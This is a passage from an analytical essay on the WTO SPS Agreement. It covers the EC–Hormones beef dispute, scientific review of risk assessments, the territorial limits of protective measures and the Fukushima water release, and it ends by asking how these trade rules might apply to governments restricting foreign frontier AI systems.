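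A government worried about frontier AI would want a rule like Article 5.7. It would also face the same difficulty, because research on the risk already exists but has not settled how large the risk is.

### How defending governments have fared

Governments that have defended their measures have mostly lost. By April 2000 the WTO had decided three SPS disputes, and Charnovitz records that the defending government lost each one: the European Communities over hormones, Australia over salmon and Japan over its tests on fruit varieties. The tribunals found a breach of Article 5.1 in all three. Japan lost again over American apples in 2003, and Australia lost to New Zealand over apples in 2010. Korea did much better in 2019. These are only some of the SPS disputes, so they don't show how often defending governments lose overall.

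Even a complete count would be weak evidence of how many strict food rules are unlawful, because governments choose which measures to challenge and presumably pick those they expect to defeat. A ban supported by a thorough risk assessment is less likely to reach a panel.

These defeats did not necessarily force the losing countries to accept the products without safeguards. Australia settled with Canada in May 2000 by agreeing to admit salmon that met sanitary processing standards. Japan agreed to change its testing rules by the end of 1999.

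### Does scientific review take back the right?

Critics argue that a government can lose its chosen level of protection even if no tribunal objects to that level. If it cannot prove a risk to a panel's satisfaction, it cannot protect its people from that risk, however little of it they want to accept. The title of a 2000 article by Wagner says that the WTO's interpretation of the agreement has "undermined" governments' right to set their level of protection.

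Gruszczynski considers the case law broadly faithful to the treaty, but he thinks some of its requirements could defeat the right to choose a level of protection in borderline cases. One is the demand for specific evidence. If a food gives cancer to one person in a million, scientists may never detect the effect in a study of that food. They might have to infer it from broader research, which a panel may reject as too general. For low risks, he concludes, the right may be "rather illusory". He also worries about the exclusion of theoretical risks, because some dangers that scientists cannot yet confirm will turn out to be real.

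He also objects to the ruling against Japan's restrictions on American apples. The panel found the strictness of Japan's measure out of proportion to the risk, which it considered "negligible". One of its experts had defined negligible as a likelihood between zero and one in a million. If raisins carried a cancer risk of 1 in 2,000,000 and ten million people in a country ate them regularly, they would cause five cancers. A government might reasonably want to prevent these, but a panel that followed the apples ruling could call the risk negligible and strike down a strict measure. The panel would then have decided how much risk is worth worrying about, a decision the agreement leaves to each member.

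The United States' answer to this in the apples dispute was that the scientists wrote "negligible" instead of "zero" only because science can never completely exclude an event. If that is right, Japan had little evidence of any real risk, and the panel did not override Japan's choice of how much risk to accept. The outcome may therefore have been correct, but the panel's reasoning would be a threat to a government with good evidence of a small risk, as with the raisins.

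Du also argues that before 2008 panels came close to redoing the science themselves, although the Appellate Body had said they should not. In the dispute over fruit varieties, the panel began with its own experts' opinions and paid little attention to Japan's assessment. In the apples dispute, Japan asked for some discretion in how it weighed the evidence, and the Appellate Body refused. Du argues that the panels should have started with Japan's approach and asked whether it was reasonable, though he does not claim that Japan should have won either case.

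The defence of scientific review is that it checks a government's reasoning without questioning how much risk it accepts. Suppose the country that banned figs made a mistake in its calculations, and the risk at the international limit is really 1 in 10,000,000. A panel can find the mistake and still accept the country's choice of a risk no higher than 1 in 1,000,000. Figs at the international limit already meet that level, so the ban serves no purpose. Without scientific review, a government could use any study that suited it to justify a ban that protects its farmers. The economist and lawyer Alan Sykes, whom Gruszczynski cites, warned that unlimited reliance on minority opinions would make the risk assessment a minimal hurdle, because a government can always find a dissenting expert.

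The defence has become stronger since 2008, when the Appellate Body told panels to review the government's risk assessment and not to substitute their own. Du was unsure whether this would apply beyond disputes about human health, but the Appellate Body used a similar approach for a plant disease in the Australian apples dispute of 2010. According to Prévost's *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement*, a panel checks only whether the underlying science is legitimate by the standards of the relevant scientific community. It examines the government's reasoning more closely, and that reasoning must be objective, coherent and sufficiently supported by the science. Australia still lost, so the review remains demanding.

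But reasoning and tolerance are hard to separate when the data allow more than one conclusion. Suppose scientists have good data on the fig toxin only at high doses. If they assume that risk falls in proportion to the dose, they get the figure of 1 in 100,000 at the international limit. If they assume a safe threshold, the risk at the limit may be zero. A government that chooses the first assumption is being cautious, and a panel that rejected it would be overruling that caution even if it claimed only to correct the science. Prévost makes the general point that scientists fill gaps in knowledge with assumptions that involve subjective judgment. Under the 2010 approach, the government should be able to use the cautious assumption if respected scientists also use it and the government explains its choice.

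According to Prévost, a government may respond to public fear by choosing a high level of protection, but only after science has established that there is a risk. She considers this rule insensitive to how food regulation works, since governments often respond sincerely to fears that have no scientific basis. But a measure based on sincere fear shuts out foreign producers just as effectively as one based on invented fear, and panels would have difficulty telling them apart.

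The defenders' case is strongest when scientists can measure the harm reasonably well and the dispute is about how to prevent it. In the main fig example, the country loses only a ban that it did not need to achieve its chosen level of protection. The critics are most persuasive about very small or very new risks, because a government may be unable to produce the specific evidence that a panel expects. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would be such a risk, since none has happened and there is no record from which to estimate its likelihood.

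## The EC–Hormones dispute

The first SPS dispute to reach a ruling was about a risk that was small, if it existed at all. In the 1980s the European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the European Union (EU), banned meat from cattle given hormones to speed their growth. Many Europeans feared that traces of the hormones in the meat could cause cancer. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used the hormones, considered the meat safe and challenged the ban at the WTO. They won in 1998, but the EC kept its ban.

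### Six hormones and two directives

The dispute concerned six hormones. People and cattle naturally produce three of them: oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone. The other three, trenbolone, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA), are synthetic and mimic the natural ones. American farmers mix MGA into cattle feed. They implant the other five as pellets in the animal's ear, which the slaughterhouse throws away.

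European consumers turned against hormones in the 1970s. According to the 1997 panel report, French veal producers had illegally used another hormone, DES, and Italians suspected veal of causing hormonal irregularities in adolescents. Consumer organisations called for a boycott, and the veal market suffered badly. In July 1981 the EC's Council of Ministers banned giving hormones to farm animals through a directive, a law that binds the member states. The directive let member states keep permitting five of the six hormones for growth promotion while scientists studied them. The general ban covered the sixth, MGA.

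The scientists, led by Professor G.E. Lamming, reported in 1982 that the three natural hormones would not harm consumers if farmers used them under appropriate conditions, and asked for more data on trenbolone and zeranol. In 1984 the European Commission proposed to allow controlled use of the natural hormones, but the European Parliament and the Council rejected this. The Council banned all five hormones for growth promotion in a directive of December 1985. The European Court of Justice annulled the directive on procedural grounds, so the Council adopted the ban again in March 1988. The ban covered both European and imported meat, but vets could still use the natural hormones to treat animals or manage breeding.

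EC lawmakers were therefore stricter than their advisers had recommended. A government may do this when its advisers report a small risk that it finds unacceptable, but the Lamming group had reported no harm from the natural hormones under proper use. In 1989, a committee of the European Parliament gave a different reason for the ban. It doubted that farmers would follow the conditions the scientists relied on, and it was concerned about wrong doses and unsupervised injections. It also thought only a total ban would restore confidence in meat.

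The United States took its complaint to the WTO in January 1996. Around that time, European agriculture ministers decided to keep the ban and tighten its controls. The Independent reported that only Britain wanted to let farmers use growth promoters that posed no risk to health.

### The Codex vote

By then an international standard existed. In July 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1995) adopted residue limits for five of the hormones at step 8, the last step of its procedure. It had no standard for MGA.

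The limits came from JECFA, a committee of independent scientists that advises Codex. For zeranol, JECFA took a dose that had no hormonal effect on especially sensitive monkeys and divided it by a safety factor of 100. This gave an acceptable daily intake of up to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or 35 micrograms for a 70-kilogram person. If that person ate half a kilogram of meat every day for life, the meat could safely contain 70 micrograms of zeranol per kilogram. In muscle from properly treated cattle, average residues never exceeded 0.2 micrograms per kilogram, which is 350 times less. Codex set the limit for muscle at 2 micrograms per kilogram because laboratories could not routinely detect less. It considered limits for the three natural hormones unnecessary because treatment adds very little to what the human body makes for itself.

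JECFA assumed that these substances can cause tumours only through their hormonal effects. If so, a dose too small to have a hormonal effect carries no cancer risk. The EC later disputed this assumption for oestradiol.

A Codex vote on four of the hormones failed in 1991. In 1995, Codex adopted the standards by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 69 delegations supported them. The ballot was secret, according to Bevilaqua's *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence on European and National Food Policy*. Earthjustice's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization* objects that Codex is supposed to adopt standards by consensus, and that multinational food producers have extensive influence over it.

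The EC told the panel that the narrow vote to adopt the Codex standards showed how controversial the hormones were. It also argued that Codex members had discussed the standards for years without knowing that the SPS Agreement would give legal weight to what had been only advice. The panel replied that it only had to determine whether a standard existed, and noted that Codex had adopted these standards six months after the agreement entered into force.

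*The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Burkard 2017) describes how the Commission, which once worked like a club of senior food-safety officials, has increasingly decided by majority vote since its link with the WTO began. In 2012 it held another close vote, adopting limits for ractopamine, also a growth promoter, by 69 votes to 67. The United States was pleased with the result but said that such votes should be a rare exception (USDA 2012).

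The vote is a good reason to doubt that the Codex standards reflected a worldwide consensus, but it did not decide the case. The EC also lost on MGA, for which there was no Codex standard, because a member must base its measure on a risk assessment whether or not a standard exists.

### What the Appellate Body changed

The same three panellists heard the American and Canadian complaints and issued two nearly identical reports on 18 August 1997. They found that the ban was not based on a risk assessment, that the EC had set arbitrarily different levels of protection for comparable risks, and that it had departed from the Codex standards without justification. The EC appealed.

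The WTO Appellate Body rejected much of the panel's reasoning, including its allocation of the burden of proof and its view that members had to conform to Codex standards. The correction on burden of proof made no practical difference, because the Appellate Body found from the record that the United States and Canada had presented a sufficient case on the five hormones for which there were Codex standards.

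The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the SPS Agreement applied to the ban even though the directives were older than the agreement. The EC had also asked for more deference to its scientific judgments, under a test from the WTO's anti-dumping rules. Under that test, a panel accepts a government's evaluation of the facts if it was unbiased and objective, even if the panel would have reached another conclusion. The Appellate Body found no basis for this in the SPS Agreement. A panel must make an "objective assessment of the facts", so it can neither redo the government's investigation nor simply accept the result. This left a lot of room between the two extremes, and the Appellate Body returned to the problem in 2008.

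On the central requirement of a risk assessment, it corrected the panel on several points:

- **The size of the risk.** The panel had dismissed an estimate of "0 to 1 in a million" as a statistical range and not a "scientifically identified risk". Because no minimum size applies, a government may act against a risk of one in a million if it has evidence of it.
- **The link between assessment and measure.** The panel had asked whether the scientific conclusion implied by the ban matched the conclusions of the studies. The Appellate Body considered this comparison useful but too narrow, and replaced it with the test of a rational relationship.
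- **What lawmakers had read.** The panel wanted proof that the EC institutions had taken the studies into account when they adopted or maintained the ban. The Appellate Body found no such requirement. What counts is whether an assessment supports the measure, so it does not matter that the directives never mentioned the studies.
- **Minority science.** An assessment may present both mainstream and dissenting views. The Appellate Body thought the freedom to follow a minority opinion especially relevant where the risk is life-threatening and appears imminent.
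- **Misuse.** The panel had excluded the danger that farmers would misuse hormones, because it regarded enforcement as a matter of risk management. The Appellate Body called it a fundamental legal error to rule out such risks in advance.

These corrections made the agreement much more favourable to cautious governments than it had been under the panel's reading, but a government still had to produce a risk assessment.

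### Precaution

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that governments may act against a serious threat without waiting for full scientific certainty. The EC argued that this had become a general rule of international law, and that a tribunal should interpret the duty to assess risks in light of it. A government could then act before scientists around the world agreed on whether a risk was possible or how large it was. The United States answered that precaution was an "approach" and not a principle of law. Canada thought it might become one in the future.

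The Appellate Body declined to decide the precautionary principle's status in international law, saying that doing so was unnecessary and probably imprudent. It held that governments cannot use the principle to excuse a measure that breaks the SPS Agreement's rules, because nothing in the agreement allows this. It also found that the agreement reflects precaution in Article 5.7, which covers provisional measures, and in Article 3.3, since a government that chooses more protection than an international standard provides is being cautious.

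Panels should bear governments' prudence in mind, so precaution can make a panel more willing to accept limited evidence, but it cannot replace a risk assessment. The EC could have defended the ban as a provisional measure under Article 5.7, but told the panel it was not relying on that provision.

The principle's wider legal status remained unsettled. In 2006, a WTO panel ruling on European approvals of genetically modified crops also declined to decide it.

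### Eggs, broccoli and piglets

The panel based its finding of arbitrary differences in protection on two comparisons, one of them with hormones that occur naturally in food. The EC allowed no residues of growth hormones in meat but set no limit on the hormones in eggs and broccoli, which can contain more than treatment adds to meat. The Appellate Body thought this comparison absurd, because removing natural hormones from the diet would require a massive government intervention in nature and in people's ordinary lives. It also accepted that the EC could allow vets to use hormones, since they treat animals only occasionally and under strict conditions.

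The other comparison was with carbadox and olaquindox, two growth-promoting antimicrobial drugs that European farmers could add to piglets' feed. Carbadox is known to cause cancer by damaging genes, but the EC set no limit on its residues. The EC argued that practically none of it reached the pork people ate and that farmers had no alternative with the same effect. The panel's experts said that some residue always remains, and one of them named a readily available alternative. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the difference in treatment was unjustifiable.

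The Appellate Body nevertheless reversed the finding of a breach, because it was not persuaded that the difference resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The panel had inferred that it did, partly from the size of the difference and partly from the EC's interest in reducing its beef surplus. The Appellate Body gave more weight to the record of European lawmaking, which showed deep public anxiety about cancer, smuggled veterinary drugs and the quality of meat. The EC had also banned its own farmers from using the hormones.

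The Appellate Body cleared the EC of protectionism but still ruled against it. It accepted that the fear behind the hormone ban was sincere, but this could not replace scientific support. Australia also lost a case later in 1998, over a salmon ban that, unlike the EC's ban, looked like a disguised trade barrier.

### Why the ban still lost

The Appellate Body had to decide whether any risk assessment before the panel reasonably supported the ban. The EC's evidence was insufficient for each kind of risk it had raised.

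The EC's most relevant studies, which dealt directly with hormone residues in meat, did not support a ban. The panel had accepted that the Lamming report and two JECFA reports, of 1988 and 1989, met the minimum requirements of a risk assessment. However, the research on growth promotion had concluded that the five hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

The studies that did find a cancer risk were too general. The EC relied particularly on 1987 publications of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, together with articles and opinions by individual scientists. This evidence showed that hormones of these kinds can cause cancer, but it did not cover the residues that remain in meat after farmers use the hormones to promote growth. A substance that causes cancer at one dose may be harmless at a much smaller dose, so the general finding did not establish that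 the meat was dangerous. The panel's experts also said that JECFA had already taken the agency's data into account.

The EC's most helpful witness was Dr Lucier, one of the experts advising the panel. He told the panel that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer, and that perhaps several thousand of those cases were related to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in food. He estimated that one case per million women would come from eating meat containing oestrogens used to promote growth, even if farmers used them as prescribed.

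The panel misquoted him. It thought his figure covered all the oestrogen in treated meat, when he meant only the small part that treatment adds. The Appellate Body acknowledged the mistake but did not think it showed bad faith. It calculated in a footnote that, if the estimate was realistic, up to 371 of the EU's 371 million people could get cancer in this way. (Lucier's estimate was for breast cancer in women, so about half that number would fit it better.)

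Even so, the Appellate Body did not consider Lucier's opinion sufficient. He had not based it on his own research into residues in meat from treated cattle, and a single opinion of this kind could not outweigh the studies that had examined those residues. This is consistent with allowing governments to rely on minority science, because the Appellate Body had in mind qualified scientists who "have investigated the particular issue at hand".

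The result is still uncomfortable for anyone who thinks the agreement protects a choice of zero risk. The EC said it would not accept any increase in cancer risk, and a risk did not have to reach a minimum size to justify a ban. A well-established risk of one extra cancer per million women would therefore have given the ban a rational basis. The EC lost before the Appellate Body because it had no specific study showing that the risk was above zero.

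Misuse was probably the EC's best argument. The safety studies assumed good veterinary practice, so they did not cover what would happen if farmers gave too much of a hormone or injected it in the wrong place. The Appellate Body had just confirmed that a government may take such risks into account. But the EC had only pointed out the assumption and had not assessed what would happen if farmers ignored it. It did not give the panel the original studies and evidence behind the European Parliament's 1989 report. A scientific conference in 1995 had included a workshop on detection and control, but only one of its papers discussed the problem systematically, and that paper offered a theoretical framework without investigating what happened on American and Canadian farms or at European borders. The Appellate Body said the paper might be the beginning of an assessment "at best".

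The panel had pointed out that farmers can break a ban just as they can break a rule on dosage, and Europe already had a black market in hormones. A proper assessment would therefore also have needed evidence that misuse would be worse if the EC allowed the hormones under strict conditions than if it banned them. Under a similar rule for AI, a government that feared the misuse of a foreign system would have to examine how likely the misuse was and how much a ban would reduce it, rather than just describe what criminals might plausibly do with the system.

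There was almost no evidence on MGA. The United States and Canada said they had assessed it but refused to submit the studies, which were confidential and belonged to companies. The EC complained that the panel had condoned this refusal, but the Appellate Body upheld the finding that the EC had no risk assessment for MGA. This seems hard on importing governments, which may have to justify their caution about a product while the exporters hold the best data. Governments that want to assess a foreign AI system could face the same problem if the developer doesn't share its test results.

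### Retaliation and a second ruling

The EC had until May 1999 to comply. It commissioned new research and left the ban in place. In July 1999, WTO arbitrators capped trade retaliation at US$116.8 million a year for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada. These amounts were estimates of the beef exports each country lost because of the ban, and both were far lower than the complainants had requested. The United States then put 100 per cent duties on a list of European goods that included Roquefort cheese, foie gras and mustard. It spared Britain, which had opposed the ban.

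The EC's veterinary committee issued new opinions in 1999, 2000 and 2002. Its most important conclusion was that oestradiol-17β can start tumours by damaging genes, as well as promote the growth of existing ones. If that is right, JECFA's assumption fails for oestradiol, and no dose is certain to be harmless. For the other five hormones, the committee found signs of risk but not enough data to measure it.

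In 2003 the EC adopted a new directive that followed this division. It permanently banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones, this time relying on Article 5.7. The EC announced that it now complied with the 1998 ruling. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties, so the EC brought its own complaints against them.

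These complaints led to the WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) and a parallel report on Canada. The panels had found that the new assessment did not support the oestradiol ban and that the evidence on the other hormones was sufficient, which ruled out Article 5.7. The Appellate Body reversed both findings. It thought the panels had decided for themselves which scientific opinions were best, when their task was to review the EC's assessment. The panels had also consulted two experts who had taken part in JECFA's work on the same hormones, which the Appellate Body considered unfair to the EC because the EC was disputing JECFA's conclusions.

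It then set out how a panel should review a risk assessment. The panel should:

1. identify the scientific basis of the measure, which may be a minority view;
2. check that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source and is rigorous enough to count as reputable science;
3. ask whether the government's reasoning from the science is objective and coherent;
4. decide whether the results of the assessment sufficiently warrant the measure.

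For oestradiol, a panel would ask whether reputable scientists support the view that the hormone damages genes at the doses found in meat, whether the EC reasoned coherently from that view to a risk from treated beef, and whether that risk justifies a ban. The panel would not have to decide whether the view is correct, so a government could pass this test even if the panel's own experts disagreed with it. The original ban might still have failed, because in 1998 the EC lacked a reputable scientific basis specific to residues in meat, which the first two steps require.

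The Appellate Body could not complete the analysis with the facts it had, so it did not decide whether the 2003 directive was lawful. It recommended that the parties start new proceedings to find out whether the EC had complied, and the retaliation could continue in the meantime. The parties settled before any panel ruled on compliance.

### A beef quota in place of a repeal

The EC and the United States reached a settlement in May 2009. The EC kept its ban but opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle that had never received growth hormones. The quota began at 20,000 tonnes a year and rose to 45,000 tonnes in 2012. In return, the United States reduced its retaliatory duties and later ended them. Canada reached a similar settlement in 2011.

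The quota was open to other exporters, and countries such as Australia and Uruguay came to fill much of it. American producers complained, and in 2016 the US government began to consider bringing back the duties. A 2019 agreement reserved 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for the United States, phased in over seven years. American farmers still have to raise cattle without the hormones to use the quota.

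The ban was still in force in 2025, and the United States continued to object to it in that year's report on foreign trade barriers, arguing that scientific evidence shows the meat to be safe. But the EU and the United States did not mention hormones in their August 2025 joint statement on a trade framework. They promised to work on barriers to trade in food, giving health certificates for pork and dairy products as examples. In spring 2026, the United States still listed the EU among the partners with which it had announced a framework but not signed an agreement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026).

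### National choice, or a choice at a price?

The dispute can be read as vindicating national choice. The Appellate Body confirmed that the EC could aim for more protection than Codex offered, and the WTO never ordered Europeans to accept hormone residues as a matter of principle. The 1998 and 2008 rulings both widened the range of science a government may rely on. Decades after the first directive, European shops still could not legally sell hormone-treated meat. The settlement also gave American farmers a reason to produce beef to European standards.

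The other reading is that the EC paid for a choice it could not support with the required evidence. The only final ruling on the ban's legality went against the EC. For about a decade, European exporters of cheese and mustard bore much of the cost of the beef ban, and the EC later settled the dispute by opening its market to more beef produced without the hormones. The US retaliation of US$116.8 million a year came to about 31 cents for each of the EU's 371 million people. A rich bloc could easily afford this, but a small country that depended on exports to the United States might have given in.

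The second reading fits the history better. The first is right that the Appellate Body left the EC's chosen level of protection alone, but the right to choose that level did not make the ban lawful. The ban survived mainly because the EC was willing to accept the consequences of losing. Accepting them did not give the EC a legal right to keep the ban, because under WTO rules retaliation is a temporary response to a breach and the losing government must still comply. The EC may have complied in 2003, since its case on oestradiol was much more specific than the evidence it had offered in 1997, but no tribunal has ruled that it did.

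## The right stops at the border

The hormone ban kept American beef out of European shops but did not restrict what Americans ate, because a member's right to choose a level of protection covers only its own territory.

### Whose life and health?

Annex A(1) of the WTO text defines an SPS measure by its purpose. A measure qualifies if a member applies it for one of these purposes:

- to protect animals or plants from pests and diseases;
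- to protect people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or animal feed;
- to protect people from pests and from diseases that animals, plants or their products carry;
- to prevent or limit other damage from pests, as when an imported weed blocks irrigation canals.

All four definitions include the words "within the territory of the Member", and Annex A(5) applies the same limit to the level of protection. A footnote extends "animal" to fish and wild fauna and "plant" to forests and wild flora, so a country may protect its wild salmon as well as its farmed salmon. Because of the territorial limit, it may not use the right to protect another country's salmon.

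Suppose a country bans imported roses because a pesticide poisons the workers who grow them abroad, though the residue is harmless by the time the roses arrive. Another WTO agreement might allow the ban, but the ban is not an SPS measure, because it protects nobody in the importing country. A ban on pesticide exports that aims to protect foreign farmers is not an SPS measure either. A government that permits a dangerous activity without any conditions has adopted no measure to protect anyone.

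The right belongs to the state whose people, animals or plants are exposed. It can support rules that also bind domestic producers, such as the EC's hormone ban, but in trade states mainly use it to refuse foreign products or attach conditions to them.

The right works because the risk travels in goods. An inspector at a port can open a crate of figs, and if she sends it back, any toxin in it goes back too. Smugglers get around inspectors and tests miss things, but the importing country can largely achieve the level of risk it chose, whatever the exporter's government thinks of it.

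### What a lax exporter may do

Suppose a country sets no limit on a pesticide in tea, and its own people drink the tea. An importing country with a strict limit rejects it. The SPS Agreement gives the exporting country several ways to respond. It can ask under Article 5.8 for the reasons behind a measure that does not follow an international standard, and the importing country must answer. It can insist under Annex C that inspectors work without undue delay and charge its producers no more than they charge domestic ones. If the problem were a pest, it could offer evidence under Article 6.3 that some of its regions are free of the pest.

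The exporting country can also challenge the limit as unscientific or offer an equivalent method of its own. But if the limit is lawful and the tea exceeds it, the exporting country loses the sale. Where an importing country's measure requires checks at the place of production, Annex C also obliges the producing country to assist the inspectors.

The exporting country can keep its lax rule for tea that its own people drink. The agreement contains no general duty to make exports safe, presumably because the negotiators expected importing countries to block imports they did not want. The lack of such a duty does not give the exporting country a right to expose foreigners to the pesticide, and no article grants one.

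A defender of the lax country could argue that states may do anything international law does not forbid. That position is respectable, but the freedom it describes would not come from the SPS Agreement, and it would end wherever another rule applied.

Article 11.3 leaves room for such rules by providing that nothing in the SPS Agreement "shall impair the rights of Members under other international agreements", including the right to use other bodies' procedures for settling disputes. A country harmed by its neighbour can therefore rely on any other treaty that protects it, and the neighbour cannot answer that the SPS Agreement let it choose its own level of risk. However, Article 11.3 only preserves existing rights and creates no new ones. It also mentions only agreements, not customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, though nothing else in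 the SPS Agreement releases a member from those rules.

### Pests that need no ship

The SPS Agreement covers some risks that cross borders by themselves. Suppose a beetle that eats maize has settled in a country where few farmers grow maize, and the government decides that eradicating it would cost too much. The country next door, which grows a lot of maize, can inspect or refuse its neighbour's grain, but that won't stop beetles from flying across the border.

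FAO's *International Plant Protection Convention* (1997), a treaty under the United Nations food agency, deals with both routes. For the grain, Article VII recognises each country's "sovereign authority" to regulate plant imports. Much as under the SPS Agreement, its measures must be technically justified and the least restrictive available. For the beetles, the convention places duties on the country where they live. That country must do its best to run an official plant protection organisation, which monitors crops and wild plants to report outbreaks and control pests. Under Article VIII it must cooperate in reporting pests that may be of "immediate or potential danger". According to a fact sheet from the convention's secretariat, IPPC (2017), an outbreak triggers this duty, and the country makes the report publicly.

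The convention also requires each country to have qualified public officers certify its plant exports. If the neighbour finds beetles in a certified shipment, it must inform the exporting country, which should investigate.

For animals, the corresponding body is the World Organisation for Animal Health, which appears in the SPS Agreement under its former name, the International Office of Epizootics. Its members commit to notifying it of outbreaks of listed diseases, such as foot-and-mouth disease, so that other countries can act before the infection reaches them. The SPS Agreement contains no such duty. Its Article 3.4 requires members to take part in these organisations, but the purpose is to develop and review standards.

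These duties are soft. The plant convention qualifies them with phrases such as "to the best of its ability" and sets no limit on how many beetles a country may tolerate. The maize growers next door are entitled to a warning and some cooperation, but not to their chosen level of protection, which they would have if the beetles arrived only in grain. Still, even for pests and diseases, governments did not rely on the importing country's right alone when the danger could spread without trade. They also gave duties to the country it came from.

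### Fukushima: the fish and the water

Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant illustrates both kinds of risk. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had been storing contaminated water since the 2011 accident. A treatment system called ALPS removes most of the radioactive substances but cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In April 2021 the Japanese government decided to discharge the treated water gradually into the Pacific, and the first release began on 24 August 2023.

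Japan limited the tritium to less than 1,500 becquerels per litre of diluted water and less than 22 trillion becquerels a year in total. People's Daily's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026) gives TEPCO's figures for the round that began on 26 October 2026 as about 7,800 tonnes of water containing about 1.4 trillion becquerels. That is roughly 180,000 becquerels per litre before dilution, so TEPCO would have to dilute the water about 120 times with seawater to meet the concentration limit. Fifteen rounds of this size would fit within the annual limit, and this was the seventh of Japan's fiscal year.

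China banned all Japanese seafood on the day of the first release. As a control on goods, the ban was effective. According to *Japan's Marine Product Exports in 2024*, China was the largest market for Japan's marine products in 2022, when it bought ¥87.1 billion worth. In 2024 it bought ¥6.1 billion worth, all of it non-food products such as pearls and ornamental carp.

The ban was a measure against contaminants in food, so it had to meet the SPS Agreement's conditions, including the rule against restricting trade more than necessary. In mid-2025 China itself adopted a less restrictive measure. TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan* reports that Chinese customs found no abnormalities in long-term sampling of the discharged water. China reopened its market to seafood from most of Japan if exporters supplied a certificate of inspection for radioactive materials,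 but kept the ban for ten prefectures.

On 19 November 2025, China told Japan that it was suspending seafood imports again, twelve days after Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China cited missing technical documents and public anger over her remarks, according to The Rio Times' *Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute* (2026). A food-safety rule can require documents, but the right to choose a level of protection cannot justify a suspension based on anger about Taiwan, which has nothing to do with protecting anyone from contaminated fish. An official at a Japanese food manufacturer told Jiji Press that China was using the fish as a diplomatic card, according to The Nation Thailand's *15 years on*.

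The suspension apparently still stood in late November 2026. A timeline to 19 November in Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China* records no resumption of imports. The Rio Times could not confirm the measure's legal status and notes that The Irish Times calls it an unofficial ban. If it is an unpublished general rule, that is a further problem, because Annex B requires members to publish their SPS regulations promptly.

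China could turn back a shipment of scallops at Shanghai, but the SPS Agreement gave it no say over the water Japan released into the sea. China argued instead that the release broke the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which obliges states to protect and preserve the marine environment. The other relevant standard was nuclear safety, and Japan had asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review the release against it.

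The IAEA reported in July 2023 that Japan's approach was consistent with international safety standards and that the planned discharge would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". Its task force included experts from China and South Korea, who served in a personal capacity. IAEA staff at the plant later tested 19 batches of water and found tritium far below Japan's limits, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA backs Fukushima discharge*. The task force's report of 30 April 2026 again found nothing inconsistent with the standards, according to METI's *The IAEA Published a Report on its Fifth Review Mission* (2026).

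This is good evidence that the release is safe, but it does not establish that Japan was entitled to decide for its neighbours, and the agency did not claim otherwise. In the *Director General's Foreword* to the IAEA's 2023 report, Rafael Grossi called the release "a national decision by the Government of Japan" and added that the report neither recommended nor endorsed it. The review also depended on Japan's consent, because the agency relied on a provision of its statute that allows it to apply its standards to a state's activities at that state's request.

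Within Japan, too, the national federation of fishing cooperatives repeated its opposition to the release in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026). Unlike Japanese fishermen, Chinese and Korean fishermen cannot vote against the government that made the decision.

An import ban can still put pressure on a country whose activities worry its neighbours, but in this case it did not stop the release. Japan's seafood sales to China fell by ¥81 billion between 2022 and 2024, but higher sales elsewhere offset about two-thirds of the loss, and TEPCO kept releasing water. A ban also hurts exporters who have nothing to do with the activity. If the release had been dangerous, China could have kept contaminated fish out of its shops, but the ban would not have stopped the contamination from spreading through the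 sea.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Customary international law restricts what a state may let happen to its neighbours. In 1941, an arbitral tribunal in a dispute between the United States and Canada over smelter fumes held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another's. The International Court of Justice restated the broader duty that grew out of such cases in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. A state must "use all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities in its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from causing significant damage to the environment of another state. The duty also covers areas beyond any state's control and global problems such as climate change. It is a duty of due diligence, so a state that takes all reasonable care does not breach it if harm still occurs. The more likely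 and serious the possible harm, the more care the state must take. It must assess the risk, regulate both private companies and its own agencies, and, where necessary, notify and consult the states that may be affected. It may not ignore plausible signs of danger because the science is uncertain.

The opinion is not itself binding, and the Court was describing environmental harm, so anyone who relied on the duty against a foreign AI system would first have to show that it extends to other kinds of harm. The SPS right lets each WTO member decide for itself what level of protection is appropriate, but the Court said that under the customary duty, whether a risk of significant harm exists and what due diligence requires "should be determined objectively".

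That restricts both sides. Japan could not answer its neighbours by showing that its own government found the remaining risk acceptable. China also could not make the release unlawful by declaring that it would accept no additional tritium, because the duty applies only to significant harm.

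## A country that wants less AI risk than others

A government that finds a foreign AI system too dangerous is in much the same position as the European Communities were with hormone-treated beef. It wants to keep a product out, and the exporting country sees no good reason for the ban. But the SPS Agreement, which applied to the beef dispute, does not cover the risks people fear from frontier AI, so the government would have to rely on other rules.

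### Which trade rules cover AI

A government might bar an AI model because somebody could use it to design a deadly virus. The government would be trying to protect people from a disease, but the SPS Agreement covers only diseases that arrive in food or that animals, plants and their products carry, and the model carries none. A tribunal would have to read the agreement's definition very broadly to include the model, and nothing in the definition resembles a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

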